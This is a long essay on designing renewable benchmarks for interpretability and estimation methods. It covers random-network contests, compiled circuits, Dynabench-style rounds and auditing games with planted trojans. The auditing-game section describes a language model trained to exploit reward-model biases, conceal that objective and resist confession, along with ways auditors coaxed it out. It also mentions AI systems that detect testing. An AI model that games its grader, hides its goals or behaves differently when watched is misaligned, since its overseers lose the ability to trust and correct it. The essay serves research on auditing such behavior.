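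The leading published methods relied on several such regularities. The networks have no biases (constants added to a neuron's sum), so doubling an input doubles every output. A method therefore needs to average only over the directions of the inputs, because their lengths contribute a known factor. At a width of 256, mathematicians know how to construct a set of 66,048 directions that covers the possibilities very evenly. Using these directions instead of random ones, skibidi toilet got a typical error of about 0.0005 on outputs with a typical size of about 0.9. The method would work on any bias-free network of this width, but separating direction from length would no longer be exact if each neuron had a bias.

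Entrants found other regularities by fitting rather than proof. One common approach computes the average and spread of the neurons layer by layer with a formula. Entrants found that multiplying the result by about 0.992 cut its squared error roughly threefold. Several teams independently arrived at almost the same number, but nobody could explain it. The factor passes every test on new networks from the same generator, but there is no reason to expect it to work at another depth or after training. The public generator also let entrants collect far more data than any fixed benchmark provides. keenanpepper generated 499,000 random networks to train a neural network to make the predictions.

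New seeds don't fix errors in the metric either. An entrant called mliston found an operation for which AIcrowd's software counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the effective budget. The error would have been just as useful on networks generated from new seeds. The entrant reported it, declared the affected score invalid and did not select that submission for the rerun. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all substantial computation outside its counting software and planned to correct the reported errors before the final rerun.

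The choice of generator can decide which kind of method wins. The organizers had expected the best methods to work from the weights alone, but the leading Phase 1 methods were mostly variations of sampling. They made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods that use formulas. jamesrahenry had compared basic versions of both approaches and found them about equally accurate on the Phase 1 networks. At a width of 1,024, the formulas remained more accurate than sampling to a depth of at least 48 layers. A leaderboard for one shape of network is therefore weak evidence of which approach is better in general, even if every test network is new.

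### Why start with networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Running the system many times may not help if the behavior is very rare or if the system detects that it is being tested. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If the conditions are known to be independent, each probability can be estimated separately and the results multiplied, which takes about 3 million runs in total.

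The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* presents random networks as the first stage of this program. The next stage is to work out how an estimate should change with each step of training. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and training as a much harder inductive step. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how researchers might carry out the second stage by recording structure as it appears in the network during training and giving that information to the estimator.

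The objection to random networks is that they contain no learned mechanism. Their weights have simple statistics that make the averages predictable, and training may destroy those statistics. Sutter and colleagues used random networks as the control in their experiments, and counted it as a failure if a method found an algorithm in one. A method could therefore succeed in the contest without being able to find any mechanism.

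Results on trained networks suggest that the inductive step is hard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on small algorithmic tasks. The largest that the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt on one with 432 parameters failed. The random networks in Phase 1 had 2.1 million parameters. Full understanding is a higher standard than an accurate average, but the comparison shows that size matters little when a network has no learned structure to discover.

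The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample to a stronger version, in which such a method always does strictly better. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The original conjecture remains open, and the paper reports that the stronger version holds in several special cases.

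Even if the program succeeds, it may not produce explanations that people can read. The Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation could be as large as the network itself, and wants an algorithm to use it. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* likewise distinguishes the contest's task from interpretability in the usual sense of understanding what neurons represent. The contest is good evidence that private seeds can keep supplying unseen test networks, but weak evidence about methods that claim to identify a circuit, which need to be tested on networks with a known mechanism.

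### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes a known mechanism directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. A transformer alternates attention heads with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The user specifies the mechanism as a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to these two parts.

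One simple program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "axbx", it first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in four steps:

1. It works out which values each variable can take. Here, a mark can be only 0 or 1.
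2. It gives each variable its own coordinates in the vector that passes from layer to layer.
3. It turns the marking step into a feed-forward layer and the averaging step into an attention head.
4. It puts the steps in an order that respects their dependencies and fills in the weights.

No training is involved, so every non-zero weight has a known purpose. But the result looks very different from a trained network. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and each variable has its own coordinates, while trained networks tend to mix several concepts in the same coordinates.

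### Training a network to follow a circuit

Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench in 2024 to provide test networks with more natural weights. They started with a circuit, often one from a Tracr program, and assigned each step to particular components of a larger network with random weights. They then trained the network toward three goals at once.

The first goal is to give the right output. The second is to respond to swaps within the circuit as the program would, which trains the chosen components to perform their assigned functions. For example, if the component responsible for the marks receives its value from a run on "abba", which contains no "x", the network should output a fraction of zero at every position. The third is to keep the output unchanged when the value of any component outside the circuit is swapped, which discourages those components from affecting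 the output.

The answer key is less certain than Tracr's, because training may reach these goals only approximately. The test owner can use new inputs to check how often the network and the program agree after a swap. The key also describes only what each component as a whole computes, not how the weights inside it compute it.

### Scoring a ranking of connections

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses AUROC, which TrojAI called ROC-AUC, for its known circuit. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

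Take four possible connections in the program that counts "x", and suppose that a method gives them these scores:

| Connection | In the circuit? | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to marking layer | Yes | 0.9 |
| Marking layer to averaging head | Yes | 0.4 |
| Letters directly to output | No | 0.6 |
| Marking layer directly to output | No | 0.1 |

Two true connections and two false ones make four true-false pairs. The first true connection scores higher than both false ones. The second, at 0.4, scores higher than the false connection at 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6. The method therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75. Raising the 0.4 to 0.7 would bring the AUROC to 1.

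A high AUROC can be misleading when most connections are false. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, of which 20 are true, and a method ranks 49 false connections above all the true ones. Each true connection ranks above the other 931 of the 980 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But the 20 highest-ranked connections are all false. A test owner can reveal this by also reporting how many of the top 20 are true.

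### New circuits for every evaluation

The benchmark uses one InterpBench network, which anyone can download. Its owner could instead generate new circuits each time by combining RASP operations at random, and keep the seed secret. The owner would then run submitted methods on the resulting networks, as NIST did for TrojAI.

Compiling a short program with Tracr would take almost no computation, because it requires no training. Most of the work would go into choosing good programs. Many random combinations do nothing interesting or contain steps that never affect the output. The owner has to remove such steps from the answer key, or methods will lose points for correctly omitting them.

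InterpBench needs a separate training run for each network, but its networks are small, so this should take much less compute than training TrojAI's image classifiers. Some runs will fail to reproduce the circuit, and if the owner discards them, the test will favor circuits that are easy to train. Neither approach yields a capable language model, so researchers who want to test methods on such a model usually plant a behavior in an existing one.

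Secret circuits can still share features that reveal them. In a Tracr network, a developer can multiply the weights one component uses to write to the shared vector by the weights another uses to read from it. If the result is zero, no information passes directly between them. A short script could recover most of the circuit this way without running the network, and it would work for every new program. The script would get an excellent AUROC but probably be useless on GPT-2, where almost no weights are exactly zero.

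InterpBench removes this shortcut but introduces a subtler bias. Its makers train the networks to respond correctly to swapped activations, and activation patching finds important components by swapping activations, so these networks suit patching methods unusually well. The training also penalizes backup components that restore the original answer after a swap, like the backup name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A method that handles backups well would therefore gain no advantage on such a test. If the training procedure is public, developers can also make thousands of labeled networks and train a classifier to recognize the traces that procedure leaves.

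A test owner can look for this kind of overfitting by keeping a second generator secret, with a different training procedure or a different way of laying out variables. A method that has learned to find circuits should do about as well on networks from both generators, after allowing for any difference in difficulty. Many TrojAI detectors failed on image classifiers from a neighboring round, which is a reason to expect large drops. Once the second generator's networks become public, developers can study them too, and the owner has to design another generator, which is harder than choosing a new seed.

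## Replacing the tasks in rounds, as Dynabench did

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that builds tests for language models from the current models' failures. People look for inputs that the best current model gets wrong, and those inputs go into the next test. New seeds give an interpretability benchmark new networks, but they don't target the failures of current methods. No interpretability benchmark seems to work like Dynabench yet, so the evidence comes from ordinary language tasks.

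### How a round works

Facebook's AI researchers built Dynabench as a website with one page for each task. A round has five steps:

1. The organizers put the current best model online.
2. People write inputs meant to fool it and see its answers immediately.
3. Other people check the inputs that fooled the model, to make sure that the mistake is the model's and not the writer's.
4. The organizers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a new test set and add other inputs to the training data.
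5. They train a stronger model on the larger data set, and it takes the old model's place.

The main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of inputs written. If people write 200 inputs and checkers confirm 30 of the model's 50 apparent errors, the rate is 15%. A better model should have a lower rate if the writers are equally skilled and the material is equally difficult.

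*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had already collected three rounds of data for one of Dynabench's first four tasks. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers tried to fool BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. For a passage that contrasted melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons, one writer added the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model wrongly accepted it as correct.

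| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more training data |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Maximum attempts per passage and answer | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Validated error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The error rate fell by more than half when RoBERTa replaced BERT. Some of the drop may come from the higher limit on attempts, because writers then made more attempts on the passages where the model was hardest to fool. The small rise in the third round comes from the new sources, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell again, to 6.9%.

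The new data helped models on later items. Training on all three rounds raised BERT's accuracy on the third test from 29% to 46% (guessing would score 33%). Its accuracy on an older, static test barely changed.

### What became of the platform

*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dynabench had 24 tasks and 559,229 examples by 2022. But those tasks had gone through only 38 rounds of data collection in total. The first four tasks had already gone through 13 rounds a year earlier, so the other 20 had at most 25 rounds, an average of 1.25 each.

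Some organizers used Dynabench only to host a leaderboard and collected no data there. A machine translation competition did this, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a contest in training language models on small amounts of text did too.

Facebook handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also runs benchmarks for AI hardware. The goals listed on MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page include adding three Dynabench tasks a year and finding a "sustainable funding model". The software outlasted the original project, but few tasks seem to have had the long series of rounds it was built for.

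### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) whether models keep improving as the rounds continue. They made the generous assumption that people find all of the current model's errors and label them correctly. Developers then train a new model on a mixture with equal parts of the original data and the errors from each earlier round. The new model's error rate on this mixture is at most ε. At the end, all the models classify each input by majority vote.

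If ε is zero, three rounds remove every error. No model repeats an earlier model's mistake, so the other two always outvote it.

If ε is small but not zero, three rounds bring the error down to roughly ε². Assume that the original data are representative:

- The first model errs on at most a share ε of all inputs.
- The second model trains on half original data and half errors of the first model, so it can err on at most 2ε of either half.
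- The third model trains on three equal parts and can err on at most 3ε of any of them.

The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong. The first two are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε of all inputs, the first and third on at most ε × 3ε, and the last two on at most 2ε × 3ε, so the vote is wrong on at most 11ε². With an ε of 1%, the bound on the error falls from 1% to 0.11%.

Further rounds may bring no improvement. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common inputs, 25 of them hard, and each model may err on 5% of its mixture of original data and earlier models' errors. The first model misses 500 inputs, including the 25 hard ones. The second model learns the other 475 but misses the 25 again, along with 475 new ones. It meets the target because it errs on 5% of the original data (500 of 10,000) and 5% of the earlier errors (25 of 500). The third model learns those 475 new inputs but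 misses the same 25 and another 475.

The vote corrects every input that only one model missed. But all three models miss the 25 hard inputs, so the error stays at 0.25%, which is ε². The error can stay there for 21 rounds before the example runs out of new inputs, and Shirali and colleagues prove a similar limit for any number of rounds. The hard inputs never get enough weight in training because each round also includes 19 times as many easily fixed mistakes.

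A more complex design gives the hard inputs more weight. After three rounds, the organizers ask people for inputs that the majority vote gets wrong, which in the example are the 25 hard ones. These make up half of the mixture at the start of the next three rounds, so a model that errs on at most 5% of this mixture can miss at most two of the 25. After a third block of three rounds, the organizers combine the three majority votes in a final vote, which has an error of roughly ε³.

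This takes nine rounds, which have to run one after another. Adding another layer would take 27, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run more than 20.

The theorem shows that progress can stall, not that it usually does. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the simpler design on images and sentence pairs, using a computer instead of people to find the errors. The vote's error leveled off above zero, even though perfect accuracy was possible. The networks had at most about 120,000 parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

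Wrong labels cause a different problem, because no model can reliably learn inputs with random labels. These inputs reappear as errors in every round, and if their share of the data exceeds ε, they can become a substantial part of the benchmark.

These results don't apply directly to interpretability, because they concern models that learn from the collected data, and circuits have no obvious way to vote. But they suggest that a test owner should search for inputs on which all the earlier circuits fail, not just the latest one. Items with a faulty counterfactual would act like wrong labels, because every circuit would seem to fail on them.

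### Inputs that break a circuit

A round of an interpretability benchmark could replace the inputs, the tasks or the target models. Replacing the inputs is closest to what Dynabench did, but it doesn't require a crowd of people to write new ones. A computer can run a circuit and the full network on many sentences and keep the sentences where the two models' predictions differ most.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for the indirect object circuit and two others. One of these completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The other predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function. The table shows how far each circuit's predictions diverged from the network's, where 0 means no difference.

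| Circuit | Average, any counterfactual | Worst | Average, matched counterfactual | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Parameter name | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the first two columns of numbers, any sentence could be paired with any counterfactual, even one with a different place and object. Matching sentences to counterfactuals as earlier researchers had done reduced the average divergence of the indirect object circuit by almost nine-tenths. But rare failures remained. In one matched example, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The network's answer is Stephen, but the circuit's is Jacob.

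uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing on the grounds that the published explanation does not depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. That makes it a reasonable test of the explanation. But it is harsh on a circuit that researchers found using matched pairs, and most of the average divergence came from this choice. A test owner would have to fix the pairing rule before the round opens.

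The search can also provide evidence for a circuit. Even in the ten worst cases with loose pairing, the year circuit's most likely answer matched the network's.

A random sample can show how common bad inputs are, although no search can guarantee finding the worst one. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,049 independent items are enough to use the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper limit on the true 99th percentile of the divergence, with 95% confidence. MIB's 1,000 private indirect object sentences are almost enough, but its 50 private multiple-choice questions are far too few.

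### New tasks and new target models

If nobody has studied a task, developers cannot have tuned their methods to it and have no published circuit to recall. Mueller and colleagues chose two little-studied tasks for this reason, but a task stops being new once researchers publish results on it.

Writing a task for circuit research takes more care than writing a question, because the target models must perform the task reliably and each input needs a suitable counterfactual. In the year task, the counterfactual year ends in 01, so almost any later year would fit. For the indirect object task, Arad and colleagues report that every name is a single token, or unit of text, in all of MIB's models. A new model with a different vocabulary could split some of these names into several tokens.

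Language tasks are costly to renew too. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking one of Nie's examples at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two static data sets. They say such data may be worth the price if it stays useful for longer. The writers needed about 250 hours for the 3,200 test items alone, based on the average time per confirmed error. For circuits, most of the labor is in designing the task, after which a template can produce thousands of pairs.

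Language models could draft the templates. For tests of robots and other embodied systems, *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) recommends that models propose tasks, programs check that the tasks are solvable and consistent, and people approve or reject them. For a circuit task, a program could check the number of tokens, the target model's accuracy and whether the two inputs have different answers. A person would still have to judge whether the counterfactual changes anything else that matters.

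Target models are the easiest part to renew because companies keep releasing them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that many fields have no steady source of fresh test data. LiveBench, a test for language models, draws on recent news and papers and keeps its newest questions private. An interpretability benchmark could apply an old task to a model released after the deadline for submitting methods. This would reveal tuning to particular models, though not tuning to the task. Tuning to particular models may be common, given how many TrojAI detectors failed on networks from other rounds.

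### The closest existing competition

No standing interpretability benchmark appears to renew its tasks on a schedule. Even MIB's 2025 competition reused the benchmark's original tasks and models.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition whose material would be easy to renew. An entrant's program receives a difficult math problem that a language model has solved and must predict whether the model would also solve altered versions. The program can examine the model's internal values to make this prediction. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that computes the answer, so new numbers produce a new problem. The template for one triangle problem also specifies which side lengths are allowed, since some would make the problem invalid.

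The hidden test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases. The organizers run the submitted code on their own servers. They describe a single competition, although the templates could supply later rounds.

This competition doesn't need a known circuit because the organizers can run the models on the altered problems to see what happens. But a prediction can be correct without a correct account of the mechanism. In an early trial, a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time and one based on its internal representations 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error overlap, so the trial does not establish which is better.

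### An imagined round for the indirect object circuit

The following example round uses invented numbers. The target model is GPT-2 small, and the explanation to break is the published circuit of 26 heads.

1. The test owner announces that counterfactuals may change only the names.
2. Contributors and search programs submit 600 sentences for which the circuit and the full network prefer different names.
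3. Checkers remove 200 of them because the sentence doesn't belong to the task, the counterfactual breaks the rule, or the disagreement disappears with other counterfactuals.
4. The owner publishes 200 of the remaining sentences and hides the other 200, making sure that the two halves mention different objects, as MIB's public and private sentences do. The owner also hides 200 ordinary sentences chosen at random.
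5. Developers submit code, and the owner runs it on GPT-2 small to produce new circuits.

A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes too, so the checkers don't need to remove sentences that the network gets wrong. In Dynabench, by contrast, people decide the right answer.

Suppose the average divergences on the hidden sentences are as follows.

| Circuit | Ordinary sentences | Sentences that broke the published circuit |
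|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Method A | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Method B | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Method B does best on the difficult sentences but has become worse on ordinary ones. Method A improves on the published circuit without this loss, so the next round looks for sentences on which its circuit fails. If the heads Method A added are active mainly when the object is a kiss or a necklace, that would support uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's guess that parts of the network outside the published circuit respond to romantic objects.

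Contributors to the next round should also look for sentences on which all three circuits fail, for the reason given in the example with 25 hard inputs.

### Comparing one round with the next

If the best method scores 0.80 in one round and 0.75 in the next, the methods may have become worse or the items harder. Kiela and colleagues think this ambiguity is probably the main obstacle to getting researchers to adopt changing benchmarks. They reply that machine translation researchers already use a series of test sets and accept that scores from different years are not comparable. This shows that a field can work without comparable scores, but it doesn't provide a way to measure progress between rounds.

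Rerunning old methods on new items makes it possible to compare them with new methods. If last year's winner drops from 0.80 to 0.70 on the new items, a new method that scores 0.75 on them does better. Thrush and colleagues explain that when someone uploads a new data set to Dynabench, the platform automatically tests every model that users have submitted. MIB's host couldn't do this with a new task because it has only the finished circuits, not the code that finds them.

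The owner can also keep some items from round to round. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining these stable items, called anchors, with new hidden ones, and keeping the same rules for generating items and calibrating their difficulty. Anchors allow a comparison across rounds even when an old method no longer runs. But developers get feedback on them in every round, so they gradually become less useful as a test, as any fixed set does. Replacing a third of the anchors each round would slow this decline and still leave consecutive rounds with many items in common.

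MLCommons planned something similar for its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) lists risks and countermeasures, which include adding new prompts periodically, comparing results on new and old prompts, and retesting all systems. Scores could drop on the new prompts because systems were tuned to the old ones or because the new ones are harder, so an untuned baseline would again help distinguish the two.

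Another objection is that old weaknesses may return unnoticed while contributors concentrate on the latest one and developers fix it. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all earlier rounds as well as on good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight.

### Items aimed at one method

Items that target one method's weaknesses can make it look worse than an equally good rival. Suppose two circuits each fail on 10% of sentences, but never on the same ones. If the owner builds a test entirely from the first circuit's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 100%.

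In Nie's results, for example, the RoBERTa version that writers tried to fool in the second round scored 19% on that round's test, while a BERT model that had also trained on the first round's data scored 33%. On the first round's test, whose items were written to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 69% and BERT 44%. RoBERTa was also slightly ahead on an older, static test. After both had trained on data from all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 49% on the second round's test and BERT 48%.

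Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that data may depend too heavily on the model that writers try to fool, and suggest using several models with different designs. They add that Nie's data show no dramatic differences between models. The second test was difficult for both models, since BERT did no better than guessing, but a gap of 13 percentage points in the wrong direction is enough to mislead anyone who uses the test to rank them.

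An interpretability benchmark could draw equal numbers of items from the failures of several circuits, preferably circuits found by very different methods. This reduces the bias against any single method, but a new method unlike any of them would still have an advantage. Random sentences are therefore better for ranking methods, and adversarial sentences are better for showing where each method fails. Kiela and colleagues also favor testing models on both adversarial and ordinary data, since people who try to fool a model tend to write unusual inputs.

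## Auditing games in which a red team plants a mechanism

In an auditing game, a red team trains a weakness or a hidden goal into the target model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Contributors to Dynabench instead look for weaknesses that a model already has. TrojAI also used planted mechanisms, but a program examined hundreds of networks and returned one probability for each. In an auditing game, the people on the blue team usually study one or a few models, combine several methods and have to say what they found.

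### Casper's two puzzles

In February 2023, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper published two small networks and challenged others to recover the rule he had used to label the networks' training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that interpretability researchers often chose models and tasks that suited their methods. He wanted to give them a problem they had not picked.

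The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had assigned the classes by adding up the pixel differences between each picture and one particular image of a 1. Pictures very similar to that image or very different from it went into class 1, and the rest into class 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this puzzle and described how in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They took the 200 neurons just before the output and compressed their values into two coordinates. Plotted this way, the pictures formed a V, with class 0 at the corner. For each neuron, they then generated the image that activated it most strongly. Some looked like a 1 and others like its photographic negative. They proposed that 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect the negative and 121 do nothing, and that the network answers "class 1" if either group responds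 strongly.

When they disabled one group of detectors, the network did no better than chance on the pictures this group should recognize and almost as well as before on the others. In a stricter test, they replaced each neuron's value with its value on another picture that should have the same effect if the explanation was right. About 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Their labeling rule is mathematically equivalent to Casper's if the reference image is pure black and white, although the two rules look different.

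The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. In a follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but did not recover Casper's rule. They argued that the network had never learned the rule, so nobody could find it in the weights. Casper had asked for the rule but accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes Casper's conclusion that the network had no coherent algorithm. It proposes that the network roughly learns, for each value of the first number, where the label changes as the second number increases. Four of the network's 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7% of its answers. But the author already knew Casper's rule and had not tested the proposed mechanism independently. The disagreement was possible because Casper planted a rule only through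 the training labels, which did not determine how the network would compute them.

Casper also regretted publishing the reference image as a hint for the first puzzle, because it let one person find the rule just by experimenting with the network's inputs. Without that person's report, the puzzle would have looked like one that only interpretability could solve.

### Secret trojans in an image classifier

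Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a larger contest, held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The target was an image classifier with 16 trojans. Of the 12 public trojans, four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley, four by a visual style, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork. The other four trojans had secret objects as triggers.

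For the public trojans, entrants produced images or captions to help people recognize each trigger. A hundred people then chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. An entry by Jieun Yun's team beat the best earlier method, which had reached 49%. The style triggers remained hard to recognize.

For the secret trojans, entrants could use any method and knew which wrong answer each trigger caused. Five entries made these guesses:

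| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Moore and others | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

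Angus Nicolson's method estimates how strongly a class responds to a concept named in words, then looks for concepts that matter more in the trojaned network than in a clean one. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that pushed the network toward the wrong answer, and also compared it with a clean network. An auditor may not have a clean version of a suspicious network, so the two perfect results probably overstate how well these methods would do without one.

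The results are still good evidence that the methods can identify a trigger. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, even though the secret triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time. But none of the secret triggers was a style, which had been the hardest type, and entrants knew how many trojans to look for.

### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known auditing game involves a language model with a hidden goal. Companies often train assistants using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, so an assistant can learn to get high scores with answers that people do not want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere describe how a red team trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed reward models favor, and to conceal this objective.

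Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, summarize the training in three stages:

1. The red team trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. It trained the model to exploit these biases without revealing why, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which reinforces high-scoring answers.
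3. It trained the model to resist attempts to make it confess.

The United Nations University notes that the model kept pursuing the objective even after the red team had trained it not to admit to having it.

A model could add chocolate to every recipe out of habit, without any general aim. To distinguish habit from a general aim, the red team left five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had only read about them. A model that was trying to please reward models should exploit these five as well as the biases it had practiced, while a model that had only acquired habits should exploit just the practiced ones.

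Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test on their own copy of the experiment, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 instead of Claude. They wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five practiced and five not. The second stage made the model exploit both kinds more often. When they replaced that stage with plain imitation of high-scoring answers, the behavior generalized less well to the unpracticed biases. The test can therefore give a negative result, which makes a positive one more convincing. The test still shows only how the model behaves, not how the network represents the objective.

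### Four teams and two kinds of access

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages through an API and read its answers. The first three teams found the objective, but the API team did not, despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take a team a few days.

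The API team could neither search the training data nor look inside the network, but some ways of finding the model's objective require only its output. The red team had trained the model to resist questions about the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote in other roles. Anthropic's researchers could make the model write the user's next message, and Marks said that this imaginary user would sometimes "totally spill the beans".

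Sheshadri and colleagues report that the original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote messages as the user, and in 11.4% when it completed a text about an assistant with strange habits. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revelation. The auditor would also have to think of the trick, use an interface that allows it and recognize the revelation as important.

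In the Llama version, both techniques almost never worked after the third stage of training. Whether a black-box audit (one that relies only on inputs and outputs) succeeds can therefore depend on how the red team trained the model to hide its objective. One API team's failure doesn't show that every such audit would fail, even on the original model.

### Interpretability or training data

The game does not separate the value of interpretability from the value of the training data, because all three successful teams had access to both the weights and the data. Even the link between access and success could be due to chance. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the API team.

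An auditor with access to the training data can sometimes solve an auditing game without using interpretability methods. For example, an auditor who notices that the model puts chocolate in a vegetable soup might search the data for "chocolate" and find a document about reward models that explains the behavior in plain English. A company can do this when it audits its own model, but an outside buyer who receives only the weights can't.

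Anthropic's researchers also used sparse autoencoders. VentureBeat reports that these revealed features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even in response to innocent questions. This is evidence that interpretability contributed something, since such a feature would give an auditor a lead that the model's answers did not.

However, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents about the biases. Autoencoders are more likely to form a feature for a subject that appears often in their training text, so some of the original autoencoder's success may have come from its training data. The autoencoder experiments in TrojAI, which lacked this advantage, did not isolate the trojan.

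For Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers and found one that was active when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or exploited several other biases. This feature was also active on the documents themselves, but so it was on texts about chemistry and technology, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer.

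### What blinding buys and what it costs

A researcher who already knows the answer can recognize it in weak evidence. For example, someone who knows that the planted bias involves film recommendations will notice the one feature out of 20 that responds to them, while a blind auditor might spend days on a different feature. A blind auditor must also decide when the evidence is strong enough, and choose between methods when their results conflict.

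A team can investigate each target only once. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a set of models for testing auditing tools, notes that human games need available auditors and cannot be repeated once the auditors know the answer. Publishing a target also spoils it for anyone else who reads about it. The organizers could keep a target secret and invite new teams, but outsiders could not then inspect the model or check the scoring.

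This also makes it difficult to compare methods. If one team uses interpretability and another uses only the API, the better team may simply have more skill. If the same team tries both on different models, one model may be easier. A game with four teams and four targets could balance these differences by rotating what each team can access:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
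| Team A | API only | API and data | Weights | Weights and data |
| Team B | API and data | API only | Weights and data | Weights |
| Team C | Weights | Weights and data | API only | API and data |
| Team D | Weights and data | Weights | API and data | API only |

Each team uses each kind of access once, and each target appears once with each kind. If the teams take the targets in order, practice also benefits all four kinds of access equally. Suppose all four audits with weights succeeded and all four with only the API failed. If access made no difference, a split this favorable to weights would occur about once in 70 times, compared with once in four for the split in the original game.

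The main obstacle is the effort needed to build the targets. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that building the first one was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" for which the researchers had to invent new techniques. Later targets should take less work because the techniques now exist, but the red team would still have to make the objectives different enough that solving one does not reveal the next.

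### How little three successes in four prove

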